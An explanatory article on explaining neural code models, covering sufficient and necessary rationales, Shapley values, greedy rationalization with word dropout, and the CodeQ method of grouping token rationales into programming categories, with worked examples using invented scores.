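# Code fragments and symbolic rules as explanations of neural code models

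## What these explanations are and what they claim

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input or produces it. Such models complete code as a developer types, suggest method names, write unit tests and flag functions that may contain a security flaw. They do not give reasons for these outputs, so a developer who sees a function labeled "insecure" does not learn which line led to the label. A good benchmark score reveals little about how a model reached its answers, because it can get them right by relying on accidental regularities in its training data.

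Researchers have developed two kinds of explanation for neural code models. One consists of pieces of the input code, namely the few tokens, statements or edits that determine a prediction or change it. The other consists of symbolic rules, which are explicit if-then statements over named properties of code. Explanations of both kinds can look convincing without being right about the model, and whether they are right depends on exactly what one takes them to claim.

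### A verdict and a next token

Vulnerability detection is a classification task. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a task in which the model receives a function, converted into a vector of numbers, and returns 1 if it finds a vulnerability and 0 if it does not. The model usually computes a score between 0 and 1, and the label changes when the score crosses a threshold. Papers in this area often build such classifiers on CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code.

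A generator, by contrast, assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary as the possible next token, given the code so far. It picks one, appends it and repeats the process. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool that displays these probabilities together with the runners-up. A user can replace `return` with `print` in a half-written sort function and see how the model continues. Because a generator produces one token at a time, an explanation of its output usually concerns a single token. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) traces a Python model's prediction of `else` to a handful of earlier tokens, including `if`, `self`, `=` and a line break.

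Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and predicts, and they are often smaller than a programmer would expect. The common scheme, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and merges pairs that frequently occur together, so a rare identifier ends up in several pieces. The name `readFile` may reach the model as `read` and `File`. A compiler or an editor instead parses the program into a syntax tree, whose nodes stand for things like a loop, an operator or a literal (a value written in the code, such as `64`). Esmaeili points out that tokens and nodes do not match, because tokenization ignores the grammar. Moving from "this token mattered" to "this condition mattered" therefore requires deciding which token belongs to which node.

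### One function explained in both forms

Take a short function in C:

```c
int set_name(char *dst, char *src) {
    int max = 64;
    strcpy(dst, src);      // <- highlighted
    return max;
}
```

The flaw is the call to `strcpy`, which copies `src` into `dst` however long `src` is and can write past the end of the space reserved for `dst`. If a classifier labels this code "insecure", an explanation by code fragment highlights the part of the input that the prediction depends on, which here is the call. Researchers call a subset of the input a rationale when it is offered to explain a single prediction.

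A rule-based explanation might read: *if a literal appears among the first 44 tokens, then the verdict is "insecure"*. This simplifies a rule that Velasco, Garryyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Program Comprehension*, derived for a version of CodeBERT trained to detect insecure code. The function meets the condition because the literal `64` appears about twenty tokens in.

The highlighted call is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction, while the rule is global because it describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. Some rules are local, such as the "anchors" cited in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, which are conditions that keep a prediction unchanged only near a single input. Local explanations can also be combined into a global one, as when Khati and colleagues add up thousands of rationales.

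To explain more precisely how the highlighted call relates to the verdict, we need to know how the classifier's score changes when parts of the function are missing. The scores below are invented. In this example, the function has three parts (the call to `strcpy`, the literal `64` and the `return` statement), every part not listed is masked, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Parts present | Score for "insecure" | Rise over 0.10 |
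|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| call | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| literal | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| return | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| call, literal | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| call, return | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| literal, return | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| all three | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A part of the input is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from that part alone. The call is sufficient because the score is 0.60 with everything else masked, so the verdict is still "insecure". A part is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. The call is also necessary, because the score falls to 0.20 without it. The literal is neither sufficient nor necessary, because the score is only 0.30 with everything else masked, and the verdict is still "insecure" without the literal.

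A part of the code often has only one of the two properties, sufficiency or necessity. In a function with two unsafe calls, each call may be sufficient but not necessary, since removing one leaves the other. If a classifier reacts only when an unsafe copy appears together with a small buffer, both parts are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. A function may also have several sufficient subsets of different sizes, so researchers often look for a minimal one. Searching every subset of a real function is infeasible, so rationale methods search greedily.

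Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output actually depends on; plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart, and warn that an explanation which is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all, because a reader will act on it. With the invented scores, the highlighted call is both. It need not be so with a real detector. Pintore and colleagues examined a function whose flaw was a `strcpy` call and which a CodeBERT classifier rightly flagged. The lines that scored as most relevant were others, notably one with `memcpy`. In the classifier's training set `memcpy` occurred 766 times among the vulnerable functions, and `strcpy` in only 36 of them. Any security engineer would have accepted a highlighted `strcpy` as the explanation, and it might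 well have been false. (The relevance scores for this one function came from attention weights, which are doubtful evidence themselves, so the case is suggestive rather than settled. Two other scoring methods agreed about as poorly with the flawed lines over the whole test set.)

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

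### Sharing out the score: the Shapley value

Sufficiency and necessity are yes-or-no properties, at least in this form. They leave the literal with nothing, although its presence raises the score from 0.60 to 0.80 when the call and the `return` statement are there. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gives every part a number instead. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ are present, measured as the rise over the score with none. The value of feature $i$ is

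$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to a set $S$ that lacks it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds over all possible orders.

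With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. For the literal, the invented scores give

$$\phi_{\text{literal}}=\tfrac13(0.20-0)+\tfrac16(0.80-0.50)+\tfrac16(0.10-0)+\tfrac13(0.70-0.50)=0.20.$$

The same sum for the call is $\tfrac13(0.50)+\tfrac16(0.60)+\tfrac16(0.50)+\tfrac13(0.60)=0.55$. For the `return` statement, it is $\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(-0.10)+\tfrac13(-0.10)=-0.05$, because the statement lowers the score slightly, and only when the literal is present. The three values add up to 0.70, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.80.

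This formula is the only way of sharing that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable features receive equal values, a feature that never adds anything receives zero, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. This is a strong argument for the formula once $v$ is fixed, but it is no use for choosing $v$, and that choice matters a good deal.

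Computing $v(S)$ requires defining what it means for a feature to be absent. One can replace the feature with a neutral placeholder, average over replacements drawn from other programs, or average only over replacements that fit the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey show how this choice affects the result for the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). The two inputs get equal credit when the reference point is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference point is (1, 0). Both results are correct for their reference points. The choice is especially difficult for code because parts of a program depend on one another. If the declaration of `max` is removed and `return max;` stays, the result does not compile, and the classifier's training data may contain nothing like it. The classifier's score may then reflect how unusual the fragment is more than how important the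 missing declaration is.

The other obstacle is computation. Exact calculation requires $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a family of methods that estimate these values, and its general-purpose version uses only a sample of feature combinations. A SHAP value is therefore an estimate of how much one feature changes the output, averaged over combinations of the others. Even with sampling, Khati and colleagues estimate that one explanation takes roughly 3,000 model calls for an input of 500 tokens.

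### Three claims, and the evidence each needs

People who explain a code model may be claiming that the output depends on a certain part of the input (a dependence claim), that a rule summarises the model's behaviour (a summary claim), or that the network computes its answer in a certain way (a mechanism claim).

To claim that a prediction depends on a feature of the input, one has to change the input and observe the effect. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature is by changing only that feature and counting how often the prediction changes. It measures how sufficient the feature is by holding it fixed, varying everything else, and checking whether the prediction can still be made to change. The results apply only to the input tested and the replacements tried. They also describe the model, not the program, so deleting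 a literal that raises the model's score would not necessarily make the function safer.

A claim that a rule summarizes a model's behavior has to be tested on many inputs, preferably ones that were not used to derive the rule. The relevant measures are coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies, and fidelity, the share of those inputs on which the rule agrees with the model's output. A rule can have high fidelity simply because the model predicts one class most of the time. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 functions insecure, the rule "always insecure" has 80% fidelity. Fidelity is therefore worth computing separately for each class, a practice that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) records in its review of evaluation methods. High fidelity on a test set also does not show that the rule agrees with the model on every possible input, and nobody can check every possible piece of source code.

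The rule about early literals shows how much these two claims can differ. `set_name` meets the rule's condition and its verdict is "insecure", so the function supports the rule. Yet in the invented scores, the verdict stays the same when the literal is removed. Such a rule could still be an excellent summary if early literals tend to occur together with whatever the classifier reacts to. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) makes the underlying point that a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, is a different object from the model it imitates, however closely their outputs agree.

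Claims about mechanism are the hardest to support. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires them to be falsifiable and to describe a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. Experiments on the input cannot establish such a chain, so researchers have to intervene inside the network. In activation patching, for example, they record an internal value while the network processes one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Even these interventions can mislead, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work in which patching changed the output through a dormant parallel pathway rather than through the component under study.

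Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. These weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and they once seemed to offer a shortcut because the network computes them for every prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights in recurrent text classifiers often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that moving the weight in a film review from "waste" to "was" left the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model would not produce weights altered by hand for one input, and that attention may still provide *an* explanation if not *the* explanation. Neither study dealt with code, but Khati and colleagues and Pintore and colleagues both regard raw attention as unreliable for code as well.

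A rule that closely matches a model's outputs counts as evidence of mechanism only under the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found in many evaluations, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. As stated, this is hard to accept, because two programs can sort every list identically using quite different algorithms. Rationales, SHAP values, counterfactual edits (small changes to the code that change the model's prediction) and fitted rules nearly all rest on a model's inputs and outputs. They can support claims of dependence and of summary, to a degree that numerical tests of faithfulness try to measure, but they mostly do not establish the model's mechanism.

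## Finding the smallest set of tokens that yields a prediction

The token that a generator predicts next often depends on only a small part of the preceding text. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) proposed an algorithm to find that part for any predicted token. They tried it on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator. When GPT-2 continues "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" with "constitutionality", the four words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" are enough to produce the same prediction. Khati and colleagues later applied the algorithm unchanged to code models, so their explanations of code share its strengths and weaknesses.

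### The objective and why exact search fails

Let $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ be the context and $y_t$ the token that the model predicts from it. For a set of positions $S$, let $y_S$ be the tokens at those positions. The best rationale is a solution of

$$\min_{S}\,|S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_{y'}\,p(y'\mid y_S)=y_t .$$

The rationale is the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model still ranks $y_t$ first. This condition is sufficiency, as defined in the previous section, and it depends only on rank. A token with a probability of 0.9 given the full context may have a probability of 0.2 given the rationale, as long as every other token's is lower. Several sets of the same size may qualify, and the method only has to find one of them.

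Even a 50-token context has about 15.9 million subsets of six tokens. Vafa and colleagues note that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that even approximating the size of this set is NP-hard for a common class of neural classifiers. Their theorem covers such loose approximations that an efficient algorithm could guarantee little improvement over keeping the whole input. These are worst-case results, and a heuristic may still do well on ordinary inputs.

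### The greedy algorithm

Vafa and colleagues use a heuristic that they call greedy rationalization. It builds the set one token at a time:

```text
1  S = {t-1}
2  while the top prediction from y_S is not y_t:
3      for each position k outside S:
4          compute p(y_t | y_S together with y_k)
5      add to S the k with the highest value
6  return S
```

Line 1 starts the rationale with the last token of the context rather than an empty set. That token has to be included because a transformer computes its next prediction from the last token's internal representation. Line 2 is the stopping rule. Lines 3 to 5 try adding each remaining token and keep the one that makes $y_t$ most probable. The loop always ends because, in the worst case, $S$ grows to the full context, from which the model predicts $y_t$ by definition. The procedure needs only the model's output probabilities.

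In the paper's example of one round, the model predicts "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for adding "hungry", 0.04 for "The" and 0.03 for "and", so the search adds "loud" to the rationale. It then stops if no other word is more probable than "bark", and continues otherwise.

The same steps apply to a half-written Python function:

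```python
def longest(words):
    best = ""
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > len(best):
            best = w
    return
```

Suppose a model predicts `best` as the next token. The probabilities below are invented, each word counts as one token, and the table lists only some of the candidates. The `best` among the kept tokens comes from the second line.

| Round | Tokens kept | Probability of `best` | Top prediction |
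|---|---|---|---|
| start | `return` | 0.01 | `None` (0.25) |
| 1 | `return`, `w` | 0.03 | `None` (0.22) |
| 1 | `return`, `longest` | 0.22 | `best` (0.22) |
| 1 | `return`, `best` | 0.30 | `None` (0.34) |
| 2 | `return`, `best`, `w` | 0.33 | `None` (0.35) |
| 2 | `return`, `best`, `longest` | 0.57 | `best` (0.57) |

Given only `return`, the model predicts `None`, so the search continues. In round 1, adding the earlier `best` raises the probability of predicting `best` the most, to 0.30. The search adds that token to the rationale, but `None` still ranks first. In round 2, adding `longest` raises the probability to 0.57, and `best` becomes the top prediction. The search stops and returns `longest`, `best` and `return`.

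### Making a model compatible with missing tokens

Every number in such a search comes from an input with holes in it, and an ordinary generator has had no such inputs in its training. The correct probability for an incomplete input is an average over all the ways of filling the holes. For a three-token sequence with the middle token missing, it is

$$p(y_3\mid y_1)=\sum_{k} f(y_3\mid y_1,\,y_2=k)\,f(y_2=k\mid y_1),$$

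where $f$ is what the network computes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two missing tokens already require 2.5 billion terms. The obvious shortcut is to feed the incomplete input to the network and treat the result as if it were this average.

The shortcut can fail badly with GPT-2. Vafa and colleagues gave the model only the word "the" and varied the position assigned to it. At the first position, the prediction for the next word was reasonable. At other positions, where GPT-2 had never been trained on a word without the words before it, the top prediction was another "the".

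Their remedy is word dropout. During training, they delete random subsets of the context and have the model predict the next token from what is left. With enough of this training, a model gives sensible probabilities for incomplete inputs, and they call such a model compatible.

Vafa and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language with known right answers. Each sequence has 19 tokens: 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and a final digit that repeats the majority digit. A model given only three of the 17 digits, all ones, should give a final one a probability of about 0.79, which is the chance that at least six of the 14 hidden digits are also ones. They trained one small transformer in the usual way and another with word dropout. The two predicted equally well from full sequences. The model with word dropout also came close to the correct probabilities on partial sequences,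 while the other model's probabilities did not reflect how much was hidden.

An existing model can be fine-tuned instead of retrained from scratch. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, for 15 hours on one GPU, and the repetition of "the" disappeared. If dropout made every subset of a 1,024-token context equally likely, 99% of the subsets would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would almost never be trained on one as short as a rationale. They therefore kept the full context half of the time, and otherwise chose a random size and then a random subset of that size. Fine-tuning did not make GPT-2 worse at ordinary prediction. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out text, fell from 18.3 to 17.1, probably because the test text resembled the new training text.

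### Comparisons with gradients and attention

Vafa and colleagues compared greedy rationalization with six ways of ranking tokens. Three use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a token's vector, and three use attention weights. To turn each ranking into a rationale, they added tokens in ranked order until the model made its original prediction.

One experiment used 175 prompts built from word pairs such as Japan and Tokyo. The prompt for this pair mentions Japan, continues with an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends just before the name of the capital. GPT-2 gives the right answer with or without the irrelevant sentence, so a faithful rationale should contain "Japan" and no word from that sentence. Another experiment measured plausibility on 107 passages from stories. One volunteer ranked the words of a passage by how much they help in guessing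 the last word, and another saw the ranked words one at a time until they guessed correctly. The words shown up to that point, six on average, form the human rationale. F1 in the table measures a rationale's overlap with the human one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

| Method | Length, prompts | Share without distractor words | Length, passages | F1 with human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
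| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 0.06 | 60.2 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × embedding | 38.0 | 0.01 | 68.3 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0.00 | 62.8 | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 0.12 | 73.9 | 0.19 |
| Last-layer attention | 16.7 | 0.13 | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| All-layer attention | 14.5 | 0.02 | 48.7 | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 7.1 | 0.43 | 17.9 | 0.35 |

Nearly every rationale from every method contained the relevant word, so the methods differ in what else they include. Greedy rationales are by far the shortest, as expected, because the greedy method is the only one in the table designed to find short sufficient sets. More than half of them still include a word from the distractor. They include distractor words less often than the other rationales do, but this advantage is hard to separate from length, because a set of 38 tokens from so short a prompt will almost inevitably include part of the distractor.

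*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) repeated the prompt experiment on a smaller GPT-2, but gave every method as many tokens as the greedy rationale had. The greedy method then lost its lead in avoiding distractors. Of its rationales, 67% were free of distractor words, against 71% for all-layer attention and 75% for last-layer attention. Greedy rationales always contained the relevant word, while the two attention methods missed it in 6% and 10% of cases. The greedy search was designed to find sufficient rationales, and the shortened attention rationales need not be sufficient. Still, much of the original gap seems to have come from requiring each method to keep adding tokens until its rationale was sufficient.

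The results on the story passages support the same conclusion. After five tokens, all-layer attention agreed better with the human rationales than greedy search did. It fell behind only as it added more words to reach a sufficient set.

Vafa and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and joined pairs of unrelated sentences, together with their translations, into single examples. A rationale for a word in one translation should contain no stray words, meaning words from the other sentence pair. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 stray source words, compared with 0.40 for the best of the other methods, and 0.12 stray target words, compared with 0.44. Gradient norms did slightly better on the share of rationales containing any stray source words, at 6% compared with 9% for greedy rationales.

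Another test compared rationales with 500 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The greedy sets overlapped most with these marks (F1 of 0.24, against 0.16 for the next best method). The first source word chosen was correct in 66% of cases for all-layer attention and 64% for greedy search. Attention therefore did about as well in these tests for a developer who wants only the single most relevant token, but greedy search is better at assembling a set from which the prediction follows.

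### Model calls and operations

Greedy search makes many calls to the model, most of them on very short inputs. For a context of 500 tokens and a rationale of ten, each round tries almost 500 candidates, so the search makes about 5,000 calls. The attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so a call on $k$ tokens takes about $k^2$ comparisons. The search therefore takes roughly $500\times(1^2+2^2+\dots+10^2)=192{,}500$ comparisons, fewer than the 250,000 of one ordinary pass over the full context. In general, finding a rationale of $m$ tokens in a context of $t$ tokens takes on the order of $m^3t$ comparisons. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the search asymptotically takes no more computation than a single prediction as long as $m$ grows no faster than the cube root of $t$.

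This count leaves out the layers that process each token separately. The work in those layers grows with the number of tokens processed, which is about 27,500 in the search and 500 in an ordinary pass. With GPT-2 Large, the search took 0.30 seconds per prediction on the prompts, or 1.22 seconds when the software ran the full input each time and masked the unwanted tokens. Exhaustive search took over a minute, even on the easy cases. Each predicted token needs its own search, so 200 tokens of generated code would take about a minute at 0.30 seconds each, and longer with a larger model or a longer context.

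Khati and colleagues prefer greedy rationalization to SHAP partly because it takes less compute. The saving comes from running the model on shorter inputs, not from making fewer calls. By their formula, the length of the rationale times the length of the input, a ten-token rationale from a 500-token input needs about 5,000 calls, compared with roughly 3,000 for SHAP. An implementation that masks tokens in a full-length input loses most of the saving.

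### Where the greedy set is larger than it needs to be

In the invented trace, `longest` and `return` were already sufficient in round 1, because the model ranked `best` first from those two tokens, though with a probability of only 0.22. The search passed over them because the earlier `best` gave the target a probability of 0.30, even though the model then ranked `None` first. This can happen because the algorithm selects tokens by the target's probability but decides when to stop by its rank. The search can also fail when tokens matter only in combination, like the unsafe copy and the small buffer in the previous section. Adding either one alone may bring no gain in the first round, so the search may pick something else.

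*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "minimal". A sufficient set is cardinality-minimal if no smaller sufficient set exists, and subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. The greedy algorithm never removes a token it has added, so its result is not guaranteed to be minimal in either sense. A final pass that tries to drop each token in turn would take only a few calls, and it would have reduced the set in the trace to the two tokens that suffice.

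It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues ran exhaustive searches on 50 of their prompts. On the 40 where six tokens or fewer were enough, greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times the size of the smallest set. The average excludes the other ten, which needed longer rationales and so gave the greedy search more chances to go wrong. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes other heuristics, including a parallel local search, which looks for improvements from several starting points at once.

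The smallest set is not always the one a developer would want. In the trace, it leaves out the variable that the function is about to return. If the programmer renamed `best` to `top`, the model would very likely write `return top`, even though the function name and `return` would be unchanged. A rationale of this kind identifies tokens that make the prediction the best guess when the rest of the code is unknown, but the prediction could still change depending on what the rest contains. Bassan and colleagues use the term robust sufficiency for the stronger property that the prediction stays the same whatever the rest contains, and checking this for even one set is computationally hard. Greedy search also does not test whether the tokens in a rationale are necessary.

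### The compatible model is a different model

A more serious objection, raised by Zhao and Shan, is that the rationale describes the reasoning of the fine-tuned model, which may differ from that of the original. Vafa and colleagues show that fine-tuning leaves overall accuracy intact, but two models with the same perplexity can depend on different tokens.

The reported figures leave the question open. Without fine-tuning GPT-2, greedy search gave rationales of 13.1 tokens on the prompts, compared with 7.1 after fine-tuning, and 30% were free of distractor words, compared with 43%. The original model may really depend on more of the context, or it may need the extra tokens only to correct the odd predictions it makes on incomplete inputs. Testing the short rationales on the original model would not settle this, because its predictions on incomplete inputs are in doubt. At a minimum, one can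 check that both models make the same prediction from the full context and discard the cases where they differ.

Word dropout also trains the model to predict the real next token in the training text, which may differ from what the original model would have predicted, so it may be unreliable for explaining mistakes. Vafa and colleagues restricted the prompt experiment to correct answers because they considered only those worth rationalizing, but a developer debugging a code model would probably want explanations of wrong answers too.

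Bassan and colleagues criticize the random deletion because it doesn't specify which tokens to remove or how many, and may damage the model by hiding critical ones. They instead train a classifier with an extra output that marks a sufficient subset of its own input. One training penalty keeps the subset small, and another keeps the prediction from that subset equal to the prediction from the full input. This makes the search unnecessary, but the explained model differs even more from one that somebody else has already deployed.

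### Larger generators

The compatible models in this line of work are small. The code generator that Khati and colleagues fine-tuned, codeparrot-small, has 110 million parameters. People who can access a commercial model only through an API cannot retrain it with word dropout. More recent methods mostly try to avoid fine-tuning or reduce the search, but each has a trade-off.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model frozen and correct its output. They collect the model's scores on incomplete inputs and fit a linear transformation that brings those scores closer to the model's predictions on the complete inputs. This often matched or beat retraining on medical images, tables and multiple-choice questions, the last answered by the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Because the transformation is fitted to the model's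 own predictions, it can also be used on inputs the model gets wrong. For $m$ possible outputs it has $m^2+m$ parameters, so a vulnerability detector with two labels needs six, while a generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 2.5 billion. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in the latter case, so their correction looks promising for code classifiers but much less so for code completion.

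Zhao and Shan propose replacing tokens instead of removing them. Their method repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the context with words that a second model, RoBERTa, predicts in those places, and raises or lowers each token's score according to how far the target's probability drops. It stops when the target stays among the top three predictions after the method replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. They ran it without fine-tuning on generative models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. It outputs a score for every token rather than a minimal set, and for source code the second model would have to be able to fill gaps in programs.

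Searching over larger units also saves work. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses an informed search to find the sentences or passages in a long context that are responsible for an output, which reduces the number of candidates. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) reduces the worked examples in a prompt to a minimal subset that the model needs. In its case study, the reduction tended to keep identifiers and declarations of constraints and remove explanatory prose.

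In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the simpler question of how many of the most recent tokens a model needs. They showed the model progressively longer endings of a text until it predicted the correct next token with a clear lead over the second most likely one. For 75 to 80% of their sequences, some of them 7,000 tokens long, the last 96 tokens were enough. They used three unmodified models with seven to eight billion parameters and included only cases in which the model was right. If code behaves similarly, a greedy search could often start from the last hundred tokens instead of the whole file. It is far from certain that code does, because their main tests used prose and a program may refer to a name declared hundreds of lines earlier.

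In the same experiments, Vakilian and colleagues found that models needed more context when the whole probability distribution had to stay close to the original than when only the top token had to stay the same. Under the stricter of two thresholds, a noticeable share of sequences, mostly shorter ones, needed almost all of their context. A rationale that preserves only the top token may therefore leave out much of the context that shapes the model's other likely continuations.

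## Grouping token rationales into programming categories

A greedy search yields a rationale, a short list of tokens, for each token that a model generates. To learn how the model behaves in general, someone would have to read thousands of these lists, which are full of brackets, line breaks and pieces of names. CodeQ, which Khati and colleagues first posted in March 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026, sorts the tokens into programming categories such as loops, operators and identifiers. It then summarizes the categories over many programs, which turns local explanations into a global one. The quality of the summary depends as much on the sorting and the arithmetic as on the rationales.

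### From prompts to a table of categories

CodeQ needs a model, a set of test prompts (a testbed) and a list of categories. For their Python study, Khati and colleagues chose codeparrot-small, which is a GPT-2 model with a context of 1,024 tokens, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *CodeParrot (small)*. They trained it for 60,000 more steps with word dropout to make it compatible with missing tokens. They used the same roughly five million Python samples from GitHub that the model was originally trained on, which should limit how much the compatible model differs from the original.

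Khati and colleagues collected about 50,000 Python snippets from popular GitHub repositories, covering 2022. They used these to build four testbeds of 100 prompts each, which differ in how much code and English the prompts contain. The English comes from the docstring, the text that describes what a Python function does.

| Testbed | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signature and part of the body, cut off at a random point |
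| 2 | Docstring, signature and part of the body |
| 3 | Docstring and signature |
| 4 | Docstring only |

Khati and colleagues have the model complete every prompt 30 times, which gives 3,000 sequences per testbed and 12,000 in all. For each generated token, greedy rationalization then searches the prompt and the code generated so far for a rationale.

The results go into a matrix with a row for every possible source token and a column for every generated token. According to the paper's equations, a filled cell holds the probability the model assigns to the generated token once the search has added that source token to the rationale. Cells for tokens outside the rationale are empty.

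The next step replaces tokens with categories. The tree-sitter parser builds the syntax tree, and CodeQ matches each token to the leaf that contains it, then uses the leaf to assign the token a category such as loop, conditional, operator or punctuation. Comments, strings and identifiers also contain ordinary words, so CodeQ uses NLTK, a language-processing library, to sort these into word classes such as noun, pronoun or conjunction. There are about 30 categories in total. Grouping turns the token-by-token matrix into a much smaller category-by-category matrix but, as Khati and colleagues point out, loses the order of the tokens.

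The small matrix is a coarser local explanation of a single snippet. Khati and colleagues also offer an even coarser one that distinguishes only between code and natural language. For a global explanation, they combine the matrices of all snippets in a testbed and, for their tables of dependencies, take the median over the 30 trials. The method allows any summarizing function that suits the analysis, such as an average, a median or a maximum.

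### A small matrix by hand

Suppose the prompt is the loop header `for w in words:` and the model continues with `print`, `(` and `w`. The probabilities below are invented. Each word or symbol counts as one token, and the example leaves out the line break and indentation. An empty cell means the source token is not in the rationale, and a dash means the token did not yet exist when the model made the prediction.

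| Source token | Category | for `print` | for `(` | for `w` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | loop | 0.12 | | 0.62 |
| `w` | identifier | | | 0.40 |
| `in` | loop | | | |
| `words` | identifier | | | |
| `:` | punctuation | 0.06 | | |
| `print` | identifier | – | 0.90 | |
| `(` | punctuation | – | – | 0.10 |

The last column shows a three-round search. The model gives `w` a probability of 0.10 from `(` alone. Adding the earlier `w` raises this to 0.40, and adding `for` raises it to 0.62, which makes `w` the top prediction and ends the search.

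Two of the generated tokens, `print` and `w`, are identifiers. To fill the part of the category matrix that concerns generated identifiers, CodeQ has to combine the entries in those two columns:

| Source category | Entries | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| identifier | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| punctuation | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Which category matters most for generated identifiers depends on how the entries are summarized. Identifiers have the highest mean by a narrow margin, but loops have the largest sum by a wide one. Loops and punctuation tie for the most entries, although the punctuation entries are tiny. Treating empty cells as zeros would change the means and put loops first. The remaining column has one entry, from identifier to punctuation, with a value of 0.90.

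Combining trials works in the same way. If the cell for loops and generated identifiers held 0.37, 0.05 and 0.21 in three trials, the combined value would be the median, 0.21.

The values also depend on the order in which the search adds tokens. The tokens `(`, `w` and `for` together produce the 0.62 in the row for `for`, but CodeQ assigns the whole value to `for` because it was added last. A Shapley value would avoid this by averaging over all orders. CodeQ uses only the order its greedy search followed, so a high value can mean either that a token was influential or only that it completed a set.

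### The Python and Java results

In the Python study, the most frequent categories in rationales included parse errors, expressions, indentation, punctuation, statements, identifiers and nouns. Parse errors were the largest category in testbed 1. Exceptions, particles, modal verbs, conjunctions and pronouns were among the rarest. Khati and colleagues conclude that codeparrot-small relies more on shallow syntactic cues, such as indentation, than on deeper logic. An earlier version of the paper calls this overinterpretation, meaning that a model relies on parts of the input that make no sense to people as reasons. It lists indentation, expressions, punctuation and errors among the meaningless rationales, and booleans, conditionals and assertions among the meaningful ones.

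The dependency tables relate source categories to generated ones. Generated operators, punctuation, return statements and elements of object-oriented programming depended on a broad range of source categories, while generated natural language depended on hardly any. In testbed 1, loops in the context strongly influenced generated loops, and exceptions in the context strongly influenced generated exceptions. Khati and colleagues attribute some of this self-dependence to the mapping, since a source token and a generated token can easily fall under the same label.

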